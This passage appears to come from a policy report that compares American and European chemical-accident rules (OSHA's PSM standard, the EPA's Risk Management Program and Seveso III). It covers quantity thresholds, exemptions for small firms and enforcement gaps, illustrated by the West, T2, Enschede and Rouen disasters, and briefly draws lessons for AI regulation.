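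| Phosgene | 100 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 113 | none | 0.15 |
| Hydrogen | 10,000 | 4,536 | 5 | 50 |
| Propane | 10,000 | 4,536 | 50 | 200 |

The American threshold is lower than the lowest Seveso threshold for every substance in the table, but the margins vary widely. The two are nearly equal for hydrogen and methyl isocyanate. The Seveso figure is 11 times the American one for ammonia and propane, about 15 times for chlorine, and 29 times for bromine.

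A likely reason is that the two laws protect different people. OSHA has authority only over workplace safety. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, proposed defining a catastrophic release as one that endangers employees or other people inside and outside the workplace. OSHA adopted the definition but left out people outside the workplace. Seveso III protects neighbours and the environment as well as workers. A gas cloud thins out as it travels, so a leak too small to harm anyone beyond the site fence can still kill an operator standing next to the valve. It therefore makes sense for a rule that protects only workers to apply at a smaller quantity.

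This can't explain the whole difference. European legislators raised some thresholds to limit the number of sites covered, and the two laws also have different counting rules. Suppose a factory keeps chlorine in 18 isolated stores of 1,400 pounds each. Under Seveso III, the total of 25,200 pounds, or 11.4 tonnes, makes the factory a lower-tier establishment. The PSM standard covers none of the stores, because each is assessed separately and holds less than 1,500 pounds.

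### Where the list and the thresholds came from

OSHA compiled Appendix A mostly from other organisations' lists. Its sources included the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the states of Delaware and New Jersey, the World Bank, the first Seveso Directive and its British guide, the National Fire Protection Association, the American Petroleum Institute and Organization Resources Counselors. Every chemical in Appendix A was on at least one of these lists, and most were on several.

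Some commenters wanted OSHA to adopt the EPA's entire list of extremely hazardous substances, which had more than 300 entries. OSHA declined, explaining that the EPA had written the list for emergency planning to protect the public and the environment, and that not every substance on it could cause a catastrophe in a workplace. OSHA gave a pesticide spill as an example of an environmental threat that its standard should not cover.

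For reactive chemicals, OSHA selected the substances with the National Fire Protection Association's two highest instability ratings. It set the threshold for each at the amount it calculated would produce a blast wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch, about a sixth of normal atmospheric pressure, 100 metres away.

For toxic chemicals it used a standard mathematical model of how gas spreads downwind, with these assumptions:

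- The chemical escapes at ground level and at a steady rate for one hour.
- All of it is gas or vapour, and none collects in pools.
- The cloud neither rises nor sinks.
- The wind blows at 4.3 metres per second in average weather, over a built-up area.
- Nothing in the design of the plant holds the gas back.

Delaware had used a similar method and the same assumptions. Some of these overstate the danger, because real plants often have barriers that slow a release, while others understate it, because chlorine is much heavier than air and stays near the ground, and a cloud would disperse more slowly on a still night than in a breeze. OSHA's description of the model did not state what concentration of gas it treated as dangerous, or at what distance, although the result depends on both.

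OSHA then rounded the results, mostly upwards, and set no threshold below 100 pounds. It wanted to keep the standard simple, and it had other rules for smaller amounts of toxic material. After receiving comments, it changed several figures. It doubled the threshold for ammonia from 5,000 to 10,000 pounds "to better reflect its hazards". It cut the threshold for propargyl bromide from 7,500 pounds to 100, because it had originally classed the chemical by its reactivity and now considered its toxicity. It also removed three chemicals that the EPA had dropped from its own list after reviewing the data.

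Several commenters asked for a clearer technical basis for the thresholds. Organization Resources Counselors recalculated the list with its own formula and got 450 pounds for arsine, a poison gas, compared with OSHA's 100, and 200 pounds for acrylyl chloride, compared with OSHA's 250. OSHA called this approach interesting, said its own was "also correct", and kept its figures. If two defensible methods can differ more than fourfold, the thresholds are best read as calculated estimates that OSHA adjusted by judgement. They still have a more explicit basis than the Seveso thresholds for toxic categories, for which Wood found no clear explanation.

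The 10,000-pound figure for flammables comes from the American Petroleum Institute's safety guidance, which applied where an accident could suddenly release more than five tons (10,000 pounds) of gas or vapour. According to the guidance, clouds from releases as small as one ton had exploded, but most such explosions followed releases of more than five tons. OSHA kept the number but applied it to the whole quantity present, because it assumed that, in the worst case, all of it could turn to vapour.

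The institute objected that only a small part of a crude oil spill evaporates at once, so 10,000 pounds of crude is far less dangerous than 10,000 pounds of a lighter hydrocarbon. It suggested counting only the part that would vaporise. OSHA answered that this would require assumptions about temperature, pressure and the kind of accident, and that a substance might be covered under some assumptions and not others. OSHA also wanted to prevent fires, not only explosions. In effect, it accepted a less precise measure of danger because employers and inspectors could apply it more easily.

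The American Paper Institute, another trade association, admitted that a list of chemicals would make the rule "both over and under inclusive". It supported the list anyway because it could not think of a method that matched the real hazards more closely.

OSHA had also proposed a formula, the Substance Hazard Index, that would have automatically extended the standard to newly developed toxic chemicals at 500 pounds. Commenters called that quantity arbitrary and pointed out that the formula depended on data from a private association, which had published figures for only a few chemicals. OSHA dropped the formula, so adding a chemical to Appendix A normally takes a new rulemaking.

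### Adding different chemicals together

During the rulemaking, OSHA asked whether employers should add up the quantities of a chemical in different parts of a plant. Most commenters said no, though a few said yes. OSHA agreed with the majority that several small, separate quantities pose less risk of a catastrophe than one large quantity in a single process. The discussion did not address whether to add up the quantities of different chemicals in one place.

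Under OSHA's directive, employers count each toxic chemical in Appendix A separately. They add together all the flammable liquids in a process, and do the same for all the flammable gases, but they do not add the liquids to the gases. OSHA therefore has no equivalent of the Seveso summation rule.

Take a process that contains 8,800 pounds of anhydrous ammonia and 1,300 pounds of chlorine. Under OSHA's rule, the employer compares each quantity with its own threshold:

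- Ammonia: 8,800 / 10,000 = 0.88
- Chlorine: 1,300 / 1,500 ≈ 0.87

Both results are below 1, so the standard does not cover the process. If the rule summed the fractions instead, the total would be 0.88 + 0.87 = 1.75, well over the limit, and the employer would owe the full set of duties. If OSHA had kept its original 5,000-pound threshold for ammonia, the ammonia alone would have brought the process under the standard.

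Adding a summation rule would not by itself make a law stricter. The process holds 3.99 tonnes of ammonia and 0.59 tonnes of chlorine, so its lower-tier sum under Seveso III is 3.99/50 + 0.59/10, or about 0.14. If the site holds little else, it is far below the sum of 1 at which the directive applies, because the European thresholds are much higher than OSHA's.

The case for summing is that one fire or explosion could release both chemicals, exposing workers to both clouds, and that chlorine and ammonia react with each other. The PSM standard requires employers to record the dangers of accidentally mixing their chemicals, but only once a process is covered. However, a sum treats 88% of one threshold and 87% of another as if they measured the same kind of danger, and thresholds that OSHA rounded and adjusted may be too imprecise to add this way. Separate thresholds are also easier to check.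 The EPA also keeps thresholds separate in its own accident-prevention rules, and explains in *Are different substances aggregated for threshold determinations?* that employers never add the quantity of one toxic substance to that of another.

OSHA's other standards still apply to an uncovered process. The general duty clause also applies. OSHA uses this provision of the Occupational Safety and Health Act against hazards for which it has no specific standard.

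### What the employer has to do

The employer first collects written information about the chemicals, the technology and the equipment. This includes the maximum intended inventory, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the relief systems that prevent a vessel from bursting.

A team then carries out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong. The team must include someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. It considers earlier incidents, human error, the location of buildings and what would happen if the safety controls failed. The employer must promptly address the team's recommendations, record what it did about them, and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

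Most of the other duties concern daily operation:

- The employer writes operating procedures, including for emergency shutdown, and certifies every year that they are up to date.
- Operators receive training before they start and again at least every three years.
- The employer checks the safety record of contractors and tells them about the hazards.
- Staff inspect, test and maintain tanks, pipes, pumps, alarms and relief valves.
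- Welding and similar work on or near the process requires a permit.
- New plants, and plants with significant modifications, need a safety review before they start up.

Before making any change, the employer must also assess its technical basis and safety effects, unless the change only replaces a part with one that meets the same specification. This duty is meant to control changes like the bypass pipe at Flixborough.

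The employer must begin investigating within 48 hours of an incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release. It must have an emergency plan for the entire plant and audit its own compliance at least every three years. It must also consult employees about the whole programme and give them access to the hazard analyses. The employer cannot use trade secrecy to withhold information from people who need it for this work, but it can ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

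OSHA estimated that the standard would cost industry $863.5 million a year for the first five years, or about $143.5 million a year after subtracting savings such as higher productivity and less property damage. It expected the standard to reduce injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80% after five years.

Unlike a Seveso operator, the employer does not have to notify the regulator or submit a safety report. OSHA considered requiring notification but decided that it would duplicate reports that other laws already required. The employer therefore makes the initial decision about whether the standard applies. If the employer relies on staying below a threshold, it must be ready to show OSHA that the process never reaches that threshold.

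The duties are the same for 1,500 pounds of chlorine as for 150,000, although the hazard analysis should suit the complexity of the process. The White House's Office of Management and Budget suggested that firms carry out the hazard analysis and then apply only the other requirements that the results called for. OSHA replied that Congress had ruled this out, because the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 specified 14 elements that the standard had to contain. Participants in the rulemaking had also told OSHA that the elements depended on one another. OSHA rejected requests to exempt small businesses and particular industries as well, reasoning that the quantity present was what mattered.

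### The EPA's three program levels

The same amendments required the EPA to write rules for accidents that could harm people and the environment outside the plant. The resulting Risk Management Program also covers processes that contain a threshold quantity of a listed substance. But EPA (1996) divided these processes into three groups with different duties, based on their potential effects off the site, accident history and whether they were subject to OSHA's standard.

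The criteria are in eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability*. Program 1 has the lightest duties, and a process must meet three conditions to qualify:

- In the past five years, no accidental release from it has caused death, injury or environmental clean-up work off the site.
- In the worst-case release, the toxic cloud, fire or blast would fall below the danger level before reaching any place used by the public, such as a house or school.
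- The operator has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

A process that does not qualify for Program 1 goes into Program 3, the strictest level, if it is subject to the PSM standard or falls under one of ten listed industry codes, including those for petroleum refining and pulp mills. The remaining processes go into Program 2. For example, a city waterworks outside OSHA's jurisdiction could be in Program 2 if its chlorine could reach nearby homes.

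Under the regulation as published by FindLaw, the operator of a Program 1 process must analyse the worst case, report the accident history, coordinate with emergency services and certify that no further prevention measures are necessary. According to EPA guidance, the accident history is a check on the worst-case analysis because it confirms that releases from the process do not affect people off the site.

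The EPA's sorting takes more work than OSHA's single threshold because the operator has to estimate how far a release would travel. But the operator only has to do this after the quantity test shows that the program covers the process. Quantity is a simple first screen, and a better measure of risk then determines how heavy the duties are. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar sequence for AI, with training compute as the first screen.

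The levels apply to each process separately, and even a process under the PSM standard can qualify for Program 1 (EPA, 1999). An isolated factory might therefore have the full set of OSHA duties to its workers for an ammonia tank but only the EPA's minimum duties for the same tank. If a developer later builds houses within reach of the worst-case release, the tank moves to Program 3, even though the quantity of ammonia has not changed.

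## Why are small firms with large inventories not exempt?

In its July 1990 proposal for the PSM standard, OSHA asked whether every covered industry needed to meet every provision, because it was concerned about the effect on small firms. Most people who answered opposed an exemption for small facilities that held a threshold quantity. They argued, in OSHA's summary, that the potential for a catastrophe depends on the amount of chemical present, not the size of the facility. Several wanted small employers to get special help instead. OSHA agreed, and the final 1992 standard contains no exemption based on headcount or revenue.

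Headcount still affects enforcement, because Congress restricts how OSHA may spend its money on employers with ten or fewer workers. A very small firm with a large tank owes the same duties as a large firm, but it may be much less likely to be inspected.

### The dispute over cost

The White House budget office objected in September 1990 that the standard might bring small employers high costs and few benefits, and could therefore harm competition. A hazard analysis of one reactor may take a team about as long at a firm with 15 employees as at one with 15,000, but the small firm must spread the cost over fewer sales.

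OSHA's own figures support part of this objection. If firms passed none of the cost on to customers, OSHA expected profits to fall by an average of 3.2% at small establishments and 1.1% at large ones in the first five years. In its formal impact analysis, which counted firms with fewer than 20 employees as small, OSHA estimated falls of 3.4% and 1.2%. In both estimates, the percentage fall was about three times as large for small firms. OSHA still judged the cost affordable because it averaged 0.23% of small firms' revenue and most of them would lose less than 6% of their profits.

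OSHA disagreed that small firms would gain little from the standard. It estimated that they would bear about 10% of the gross cost in the first five years, or $88.9 million a year, but that small establishments would account for 21% of the deaths prevented and 9% of the lost-workday injuries prevented. OSHA expected the standard to prevent 264 deaths a year at full effect, so by its estimates, exempting small firms would have left about 55 of those deaths unprevented.

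OSHA lowered its cost estimate for small firms after assuming that some might avoid the standard by ordering smaller shipments more often, which would keep their stock below the threshold. A firm could also spread its stock around the site so that a release from one storage area would not set off another. OSHA presented both as legitimate ways to reduce the hazard.

OSHA offered help to firms that stayed above the threshold. It added two non-mandatory appendices to the standard, one with compliance guidance and one listing sources of further assistance, and began work on an outreach programme. It also suggested that small firms making chemicals in batches could analyse one representative batch if the chemistry changed little between batches. The manager of a small plant that had adopted process safety management reported that staff had started to question technology more than 35 years old.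 He expected savings of 4 to 7% of the operating budget. An industry group that favoured the standard submitted this account of a single plant, so it shows that a small site can benefit but not that most do.

Competition is also an argument against exempting small firms. During the debates on the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, members of Congress argued that many employers, particularly smaller ones, could not invest in safety and survive unless their competitors had to do the same. On this view, an exemption would put pressure on careful small firms, because careless rivals could charge less.

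American courts have held that an OSHA standard can be economically feasible even if it ruins some marginal firms, provided it does not threaten the industry as a whole. OSHA has sometimes protected small firms more than the courts required. When it regulated lead, it relaxed one limit for small foundries that worked with metals other than iron, because the original limit might have bankrupted about half of them. It made no similar concession in the PSM standard, where it had found much smaller effects on profits.

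### How headcount returns through the budget

Congress funds OSHA for a year or less at a time and attaches conditions, known as riders, to the money. One rider limits enforcement against small employers in industries that it treats as low-hazard. In *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024), a directive to its inspectors, OSHA explains that an employer must meet two conditions to benefit:

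- It has ten or fewer employees now and has not had more at any time in the previous 12 months.
- Its industry has a lower injury and illness rate than the national average.

The rate in the second condition counts cases in which a worker had to take days off, do restricted work or transfer to another job. OSHA updates the list of qualifying industries every year.

If an employer meets both conditions, OSHA may not carry out a programmed safety inspection, which is one that it schedules by neutral criteria and not in response to a report of danger. It may still do the following:

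- give advice and training, and conduct surveys and studies
- respond to a complaint from a current employee
- act against an imminent danger
- act against health hazards
- investigate an accident that kills a worker or puts at least two in hospital
- investigate claims that an employer punished someone for using their rights under the Act

Some of these exceptions are narrow. After an employee complains about a safety hazard, OSHA can issue a citation for any violation it finds, but it can impose a fine only if the violation was wilful or the employer fails to correct it in time. If a former employee or a neighbour reports the same hazard, OSHA normally cannot respond. An employer must report an accident in which one worker is hospitalised or loses an eye, but such a report alone does not allow OSHA to inspect. After a death, OSHA can cite only the conditions related to it. If inspectors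 discover too late that an employer was exempt, they cannot even send it a letter warning about the safety hazards they saw.

The rider applies only to OSHA's federal funding, and the employer must still comply with the standard. States that run their own workplace safety programmes can pay for these inspections themselves, and the EPA has a separate budget for enforcing its accident-prevention rules.

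### Chemical sites that count as low-hazard

None of the exceptions mentions the PSM standard. *PSM Covered Chemical Facilities National Emphasis Program* (2017) describes how OSHA chooses which covered sites to inspect. OSHA compiles lists from EPA filings, past citations, industry codes and local knowledge, then selects sites at random within several categories. It does not use headcount to build the lists. But according to the consultancy Primatech, inspectors must check whether the rider exempts a site before they carry out one of these programmed inspections.

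The second condition often doesn't keep chemical sites out of the exemption. *Low-Hazard Industries Table of NAICS under the Appropriations Act* (Gilmore, 2026) lists the industries that had fewer than 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024. They include petroleum refineries, petroleum terminals, many chemical wholesalers, and manufacturers of petrochemicals, industrial gases, basic chemicals and explosives. A typical refinery has far too many employees to be exempt, but a small chemical wholesaler could meet both conditions.

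The ten-person water-treatment supplier has thirty tonnes of chlorine, about 44 times the PSM threshold. The chlorine is equally dangerous whoever owns it, but OSHA's power to schedule a safety inspection of the tank depends on the owner's main business and total staff. OSHA cannot schedule one if the supplier's main business puts it among the chemical wholesalers on the list, but it can if that business is running a water supply, an industry not on the list. It could also schedule an inspection of an identical ten-worker depot owned by a large corporation, because the rider counts all of an employer's staff.

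In its budget request for 2015, OSHA asked Congress for authority to inspect small employers covered by the PSM standard or the EPA's accident-prevention rules. It evidently did not think that the exception for health hazards was enough for PSM sites, though that exception might seem to let inspectors in where there is a toxic gas. Safety News Alert's *OSHA wants to inspect the smallest businesses* quotes OSHA's reason, that neither headcount nor injury rates predict catastrophes. OSHA cited the fertiliser company in West, Texas, which had nine workers when an explosion there killed 14 people in 2013.

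Congress did not make the change permanent law. A later budget agreement carried over the old exemption, according to ISHN's *New silica rule stays on track in budget deal*. The proposed wording in OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* still has the same six exceptions, none of them for PSM sites.

### Why injury rates say little about disasters

Everyday injuries are frequent enough to produce useful annual statistics, but disasters are too rare to affect those statistics much. In a hypothetical industry with 10,000 full-time workers, falls, strains and cuts cause 100 recorded cases a year, a rate of 1.0 per 100 workers. Once every 20 years, an explosion injures another 30 workers. The explosion risk does not affect the rate in the other 19 years, and in the year of the explosion the rate rises only to 1.3, which is below the current cut-off of 1.4. The rate covers only workers,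 so it excludes any injured neighbours.

OSHA's estimates from 1992 suggest the real effect is smaller still. OSHA attributed an average of 330 deaths and 1,918 injuries and illnesses a year to major accidents with hazardous materials between 1983 and 1990, and estimated that about 3 million people worked at the sites the standard would cover. That is roughly 0.06 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year. Preventing all of these accidents, or doubling their number, would have moved few industries across a cut-off of 1.4.

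Refineries show how the two kinds of risk can differ. They are on the 2026 list of low-hazard industries, yet OSHA described 11 serious refinery accidents between 2010 and early 2017 that killed 16 workers. Seven of the 16 died when a heat exchanger burst. The precautions also differ, since gloves and non-slip floors prevent many ordinary injuries but do not stop a corroded vessel from bursting. *OSHA requesting permission to inspect “small businesses” who have PSM covered processes*, a post on the safety blog SAFTENG, makes this point and cites the Baker report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. That report called for companies to treat process risks separately from the risk of personal injury.

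The rate also covers a whole industry rather than a single site. A chemical wholesaler with a neglected chlorine tank has the same official rate as one that sells only soap, if both have the same industry code. OSHA has to use the code for an employer's main business, even when the workers are doing more dangerous work.

### Two small firms

S.E. Fireworks was a small company run by two owners in a residential part of Enschede. On 13 May 2000 a fire at its depot set off a series of explosions that killed 23 people, including four firefighters, and injured nearly 1,000. Common estimates put the stock at about 177 tonnes of fireworks. The explosions destroyed about 400 homes, so most of the people at risk had no connection with the company, and nobody could have estimated their number from the size of its payroll.

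Seveso II was in force at the time and had thresholds for explosives. The depot's permit also limited what it could store, but Dutch investigators found heavier fireworks there than the permit allowed. A quantity limit gave little protection when the authorities did not know what was in the containers, but a headcount limit would not have depended on the contents at all.

T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees and made a petrol additive. On 19 December 2007 the cooling of its reactor failed during a batch, the reaction ran out of control, and the reactor burst and exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, reported that the explosion killed four people and injured 32, most of whom worked at other businesses nearby.

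T2's main ingredients, which included metallic sodium and an organic solvent, were not on OSHA's list of toxic and reactive chemicals, so the PSM standard could have covered the process only under the general 10,000-pound rule for flammable gases and liquids. That rule depends on how much fuel is present, but the immediate danger at T2 was a reaction that produced heat faster than the cooling system could remove it. T2 is therefore weak evidence for quantity triggers, but it doesn't support an exemption for small firms either. With 12 employees, the company was just too large for the funding rider, and any exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees would have included it.

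### Accident records and facility size

Two accidents can show that small firms are capable of causing disasters, but not how often they do. To study accident rates, Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues used the accident histories that companies must file under the US EPA's Risk Management Program. They took filings from about 15,000 facilities in the late 1990s and compared sites that had reported accidents with those that had not. Accidents were more common at facilities with more employees and at those that held more chemicals relative to the EPA's thresholds.

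This gives some support to the case for concentrating on large facilities, but the comparison is per facility. A large plant has more pipes, valves and deliveries than a small one, so it would have more accidents even if it ran each piece of equipment equally safely. The filings also come only from sites that already exceed a threshold. An agency can use them to decide which covered sites to visit first, but not to conclude that a small firm with a given quantity of chlorine is safer than a large firm with the same quantity.

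### The case for taking size into account

The best argument for a size trigger in a workplace law is that headcount measures part of the possible harm. An explosion at a site with five workers will usually kill fewer employees than one at a site with five hundred. OSHA's mandate covers workers and not neighbours, so headcount matters more under the PSM standard than under Seveso III. However, contractors, drivers and firefighters can also die at a small site. The forecast that small establishments would account for 21% of the deaths prevented also suggests that they had a considerable number of workers at risk.

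Fixed costs are another reason to ease the rules for small firms. OSHA attributed 53% of the annual cost in the first five years to hazard analyses and 20% to the rules for managing changes. Both require skilled people whom a small firm may have to hire from outside. Some AI laws set revenue thresholds for the same reason. This reasoning supports helping small firms, giving them more time or letting them keep simpler records. A full exemption would be justified only if the saving outweighed the harm from accidents that the firm would otherwise have prevented, which depends on the type and quantity of chemicals it holds.

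Inspectors are also scarce. *Trump budget to workers drop dead* (Barab, 2025) compares the 24,929 inspections that OSHA planned for the following year with the more than 11.5 million workplaces it is responsible for. That is about one inspection for every 460 workplaces, although state agencies inspect some too. OSHA had 1,271 full-time enforcement positions in 2025 and has requested funding for 1,072 in 2027. It wants to move 39 positions from enforcement to advising employers, with small businesses as a priority.

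Inspections under the PSM standard take unusually long. An average safety inspection took 22 hours when OSHA made its 2015 request, but one under the PSM standard could take more than 1,000, according to Safety News Alert. Under the 2017 programme, new team leaders needed specialised courses and experience of at least six such inspections. OSHA therefore has to leave most sites unvisited, and it can reasonably visit bakeries and bookshops less often if they are small and have few injuries. Among PSM sites, though, it could choose by chemical quantity, accident history or distance to the nearest houses, all of which are better measures of the danger than headcount. The rider prevents OSHA from making that choice for the smallest employers.

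Size triggers can also change the size of firms. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. They estimated that the laws cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

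The study shows that many employers will limit their growth to avoid a legal duty, but the French laws mostly concern matters such as worker representation and redundancies, so it does not measure how chemical companies would react to a safety rule. Firms can also respond to quantity thresholds, as OSHA expected when it suggested smaller shipments. But a company that keeps less than 1,500 pounds of chlorine in a process to avoid the PSM standard has less chlorine to release there, while one that stops at 49 employees to avoid a headcount rule can keep the same tank and may have fewer people to look after it.

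## What do quantity thresholds miss, and how do firms respond to them?

Quantity thresholds suit a chemical like chlorine, which is dangerous by itself and more dangerous in bulk. They work less well for chemicals that become dangerous only when heated or contaminated, for substances and businesses that regulators left out, and for chemicals stored just across a property line. A firm can also change what it keeps on site so that the duties no longer apply to it.

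### Chemicals that are dangerous in reaction

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) measured how many reactive accidents the American rules missed. The board's investigators searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, journals and insurers' newsletters, for accidents caused mainly by an uncontrolled chemical reaction. They found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of these killed a total of 108 people, and nearly 50 of the 167 injured members of the public or forced them to evacuate or take shelter.

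More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's PSM standard nor the EPA's Risk Management Program covered. The EPA had chosen its substances for toxicity and flammability, without considering reactivity. OSHA had included only the reactive chemicals that the National Fire Protection Association rated most unstable, and these accounted for only about 10% of the incidents. About 60% involved chemicals that the association had either not rated or rated as no special hazard.

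The association designed its ratings for firefighters arriving at an emergency. The ratings describe how a chemical behaves by itself or with water under ordinary conditions, but 36% of the incidents came from mixing incompatible chemicals and 35% from runaway reactions. Bleach and acid, for example, are both common industrial chemicals, and they give off chlorine gas when mixed. A threshold for either chemical alone can't account for that danger, because it depends on whether someone mixes the two by connecting the wrong hose.

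The Board called its data limited. It could find only recorded accidents, and it did not know how many processes used listed and unlisted chemicals. If nine in ten reactive processes used unlisted chemicals, they would have had fewer accidents per process than those using listed chemicals. The study therefore can't show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous, but it does show that even perfect compliance with both rules would have left more than half of these accidents unaddressed. Firms could usually have known about the hazard, since published literature already described it in over 90% of the cases.

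The Board concluded that lists of chemicals were inadequate for regulating reactive hazards. It recommended that OSHA also cover dangerous combinations and process conditions, and suggested criteria such as the heat a reaction produces, the toxic gas it gives off and the accident history. A trigger based on heat of reaction would match the hazard more closely and might have covered the runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories. But a firm would have to test its reactions or calculate their heat before it knew whether the rule applied, and firms that fail to study their reactions are the most likely to have this kind of accident. Seveso III's rule on substances that form during an accident has a similar weakness, because the operator has to foresee them.

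### West Fertilizer

The West Fertilizer Company stored and sold farm supplies in the small town of West, Texas. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), a fire at its premises on 17 April 2013 heated a stock of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, and about thirty tons of it exploded. The report lists 15 dead, twelve of them emergency responders and three members of the public, and more than 260 injured. OSHA's 2015 budget request gave the death toll as 14.

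Northern Ag Network's *West Blast Preventable, Others at Risk* reports that in 2012 the company told the county's emergency planning committee it had up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. But neither of the main accident-prevention rules covered the fertiliser, because ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's PSM list nor the EPA's list. The company had enough ammonia to fall under the EPA's rule. Its analysis of possible accidents therefore considered an ammonia leak but not an explosion of the fertiliser, as the Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings* explain.

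OSHA could have listed ammonium nitrate under its own criteria. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* quotes the Board's finding that the substance was reactive enough to qualify. OSHA's older explosives standard also had a section that applied to ammonium nitrate, but the Board found that few people in the fertiliser industry knew about it and that OSHA had rarely enforced it in the industry.

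Listing a substance helps only if the threshold is low enough. The 270 tons (about 245 tonnes) at West were less than a fifth of the 1,250 tonnes at which Seveso III begins to cover fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate. The amount that exploded was about 2% of that threshold. The directive's ten-tonne threshold covers only rejected or substandard material.

The PSM standard also exempted retail facilities. The University of Maryland explains that OSHA had assumed shops would hold only small amounts of hazardous chemicals, but the exemption contained no quantity limit. In practice, OSHA treated a business as retail if it earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users. A farmer who buys fertiliser by the truckload is an end user, so a bulk supplier could qualify for the exemption.

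After the explosion, President Obama ordered a review, and on 22 July 2015 OSHA issued a memorandum that replaced the 50% test. Under the new definition, a retail facility had to sell small quantities to the general public. This would have brought many farm suppliers under the standard because of their ammonia. But ammonium nitrate, the material that exploded at West, would have remained off the list and therefore outside the standard.

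In the budget agreement for 2016, Congress told OSHA not to spend money on enforcing the new definition that year. The Agricultural Retailers Association, the Fertilizer Institute and several businesses also sued. According to Midpage, they argued that OSHA had to give notice and take public comments before extending the standard to them. A federal appeals court agreed in September 2016. Justia's *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016) summarises the court's test, under which an OSHA action is a "standard" if it corrects a particular hazard rather than merely adjusting how the agency detects or punishes violations. The court found that the memorandum met this test and set it aside.

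The court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether farm suppliers were safe, so OSHA could still write the narrower retail definition into the standard through the full rulemaking process. The Department of Labor told the same court in its *28(j) Letter* (2016) that OSHA had already started consulting small businesses on a revision of the whole PSM standard and was considering whether to include the definition.

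The retailers had a reasonable argument about ammonium nitrate. Their association called PSM inappropriate for retail facilities and preferred better rules on storing the fertiliser, one of two options the Board had recommended. Much of the PSM standard concerns pipes, relief valves and operating procedures, while storing a heap of fertiliser safely mainly requires a non-combustible building at some distance from anything that can burn. The argument is weaker for the retailers' ammonia, which they keep in the kind of pressurised tanks the standard was written for.

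### Rouen

Lubrizol's factory in Rouen, about three kilometres from the city centre, makes lubricant additives and was an upper-tier Seveso site. Another company, NL Logistique, ran a warehouse next door that was not a Seveso site. In the early hours of 26 September 2019, a fire broke out where their storage areas met.

*Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021), by BARPI, the French government's industrial accident bureau, reports that about 9,500 tonnes of material burned, including about 4,250 tonnes (45%) at the warehouse. The smoke plume was 22 kilometres long. Nobody died, but nine people were briefly in hospital, the authorities restricted farm products in 216 municipalities, and farmers lost ten million litres of milk.

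About half of the 8,000 tonnes in the warehouse belonged to Lubrizol, but these goods did not count towards Lubrizol's total because another operator controlled the warehouse. Lubrizol had no need to avoid the thresholds, since its factory was already in the upper tier. It had also discussed buying some or all of the warehouse site. If it had done so, the two stocks would have become part of one establishment, even if the goods had stayed where they were.

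In *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, the government inspectors Chevet, Homobono and colleagues (2020) describe how differently the law treated the Lubrizol factory and the NL Logistique warehouse next door. They count more than thirty inspections of the factory between 2013 and 2019. The warehouse had no sprinklers, no water reserve for fighting a fire and no staff on site at night. Changes in French law had twice moved it into a different category of supervision, but the company had not told the authorities, so they kept supervising it under the lightest category.

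A second problem was how the substances were classified. Most of what burned was liquid with a flashpoint above 93°C, which is hard to light but will burn in a large fire. Neither French law nor Seveso III classed it as flammable, and the inspectors found that before the fire almost everyone agreed such liquids posed little risk. The Lubrizol factory was an upper-tier site because some of its products were toxic to aquatic life, not because of fire risk. It had entered that tier in 2009 after a change in classification rather than an increase in capacity. BARPI estimates that 584 tonnes of the products involved were in the aquatic toxicity category, nearly three times its upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes.

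Lubrizol was covered by Seveso, but its hazard study did not consider a fire crossing the site boundary in either direction. The rules required the study to consider accidents that could spread from neighbouring sites, including those outside Seveso. The study's estimate of the chance of a major fire in one outdoor storage area was about 1 in 4,300 a year, while the inspectors' rough estimate was more than 1 in 1,000. The inspectors suggested cheap precautions, such as installing a surveillance camera and using metal drums instead of plastic containers, which melt in a fire and release their contents.

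The Rouen fire involved stock on both sides of the Seveso boundary, but one fire can't show how often sites below the thresholds have accidents. French statistics don't show this either. Chevet and colleagues reproduce a count of 1,112 accidents in 2018 at all sites licensed for environmental hazards, including 244 in waste treatment and 170 in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, but the count does not separate Seveso sites from others.

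### How firms leave a regime

According to the EPA, when a site's only process under the US Risk Management Program falls below the threshold, the operator must deregister within six months. A firm can get below the threshold by holding less, using a safer substance, ordering smaller deliveries or moving part of its stock elsewhere.

A firm just above a threshold can escape all its duties by cutting its stock slightly, which makes the worst possible accident only slightly smaller. Suppose a plant reduces its chlorine from 1,600 pounds to 1,400, below the PSM threshold of 1,500, and then drops its whole safety programme. The largest possible release falls by 12.5%. If OSHA's forecast of an 80% reduction in injuries is right and applies equally to the chance of a release, dropping the programme makes a release five times as likely. The expected amount released each year would then be more than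 four times as high. To keep that amount from rising without the programme, the plant would have to cut its stock to 320 pounds.

This is the worst case for the threshold, since few firms would abandon their procedures and stop maintaining their valves. The calculation also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the amount released. If a large cloud can reach a school that a smaller one can't, a modest reduction could prevent more harm than calculated.

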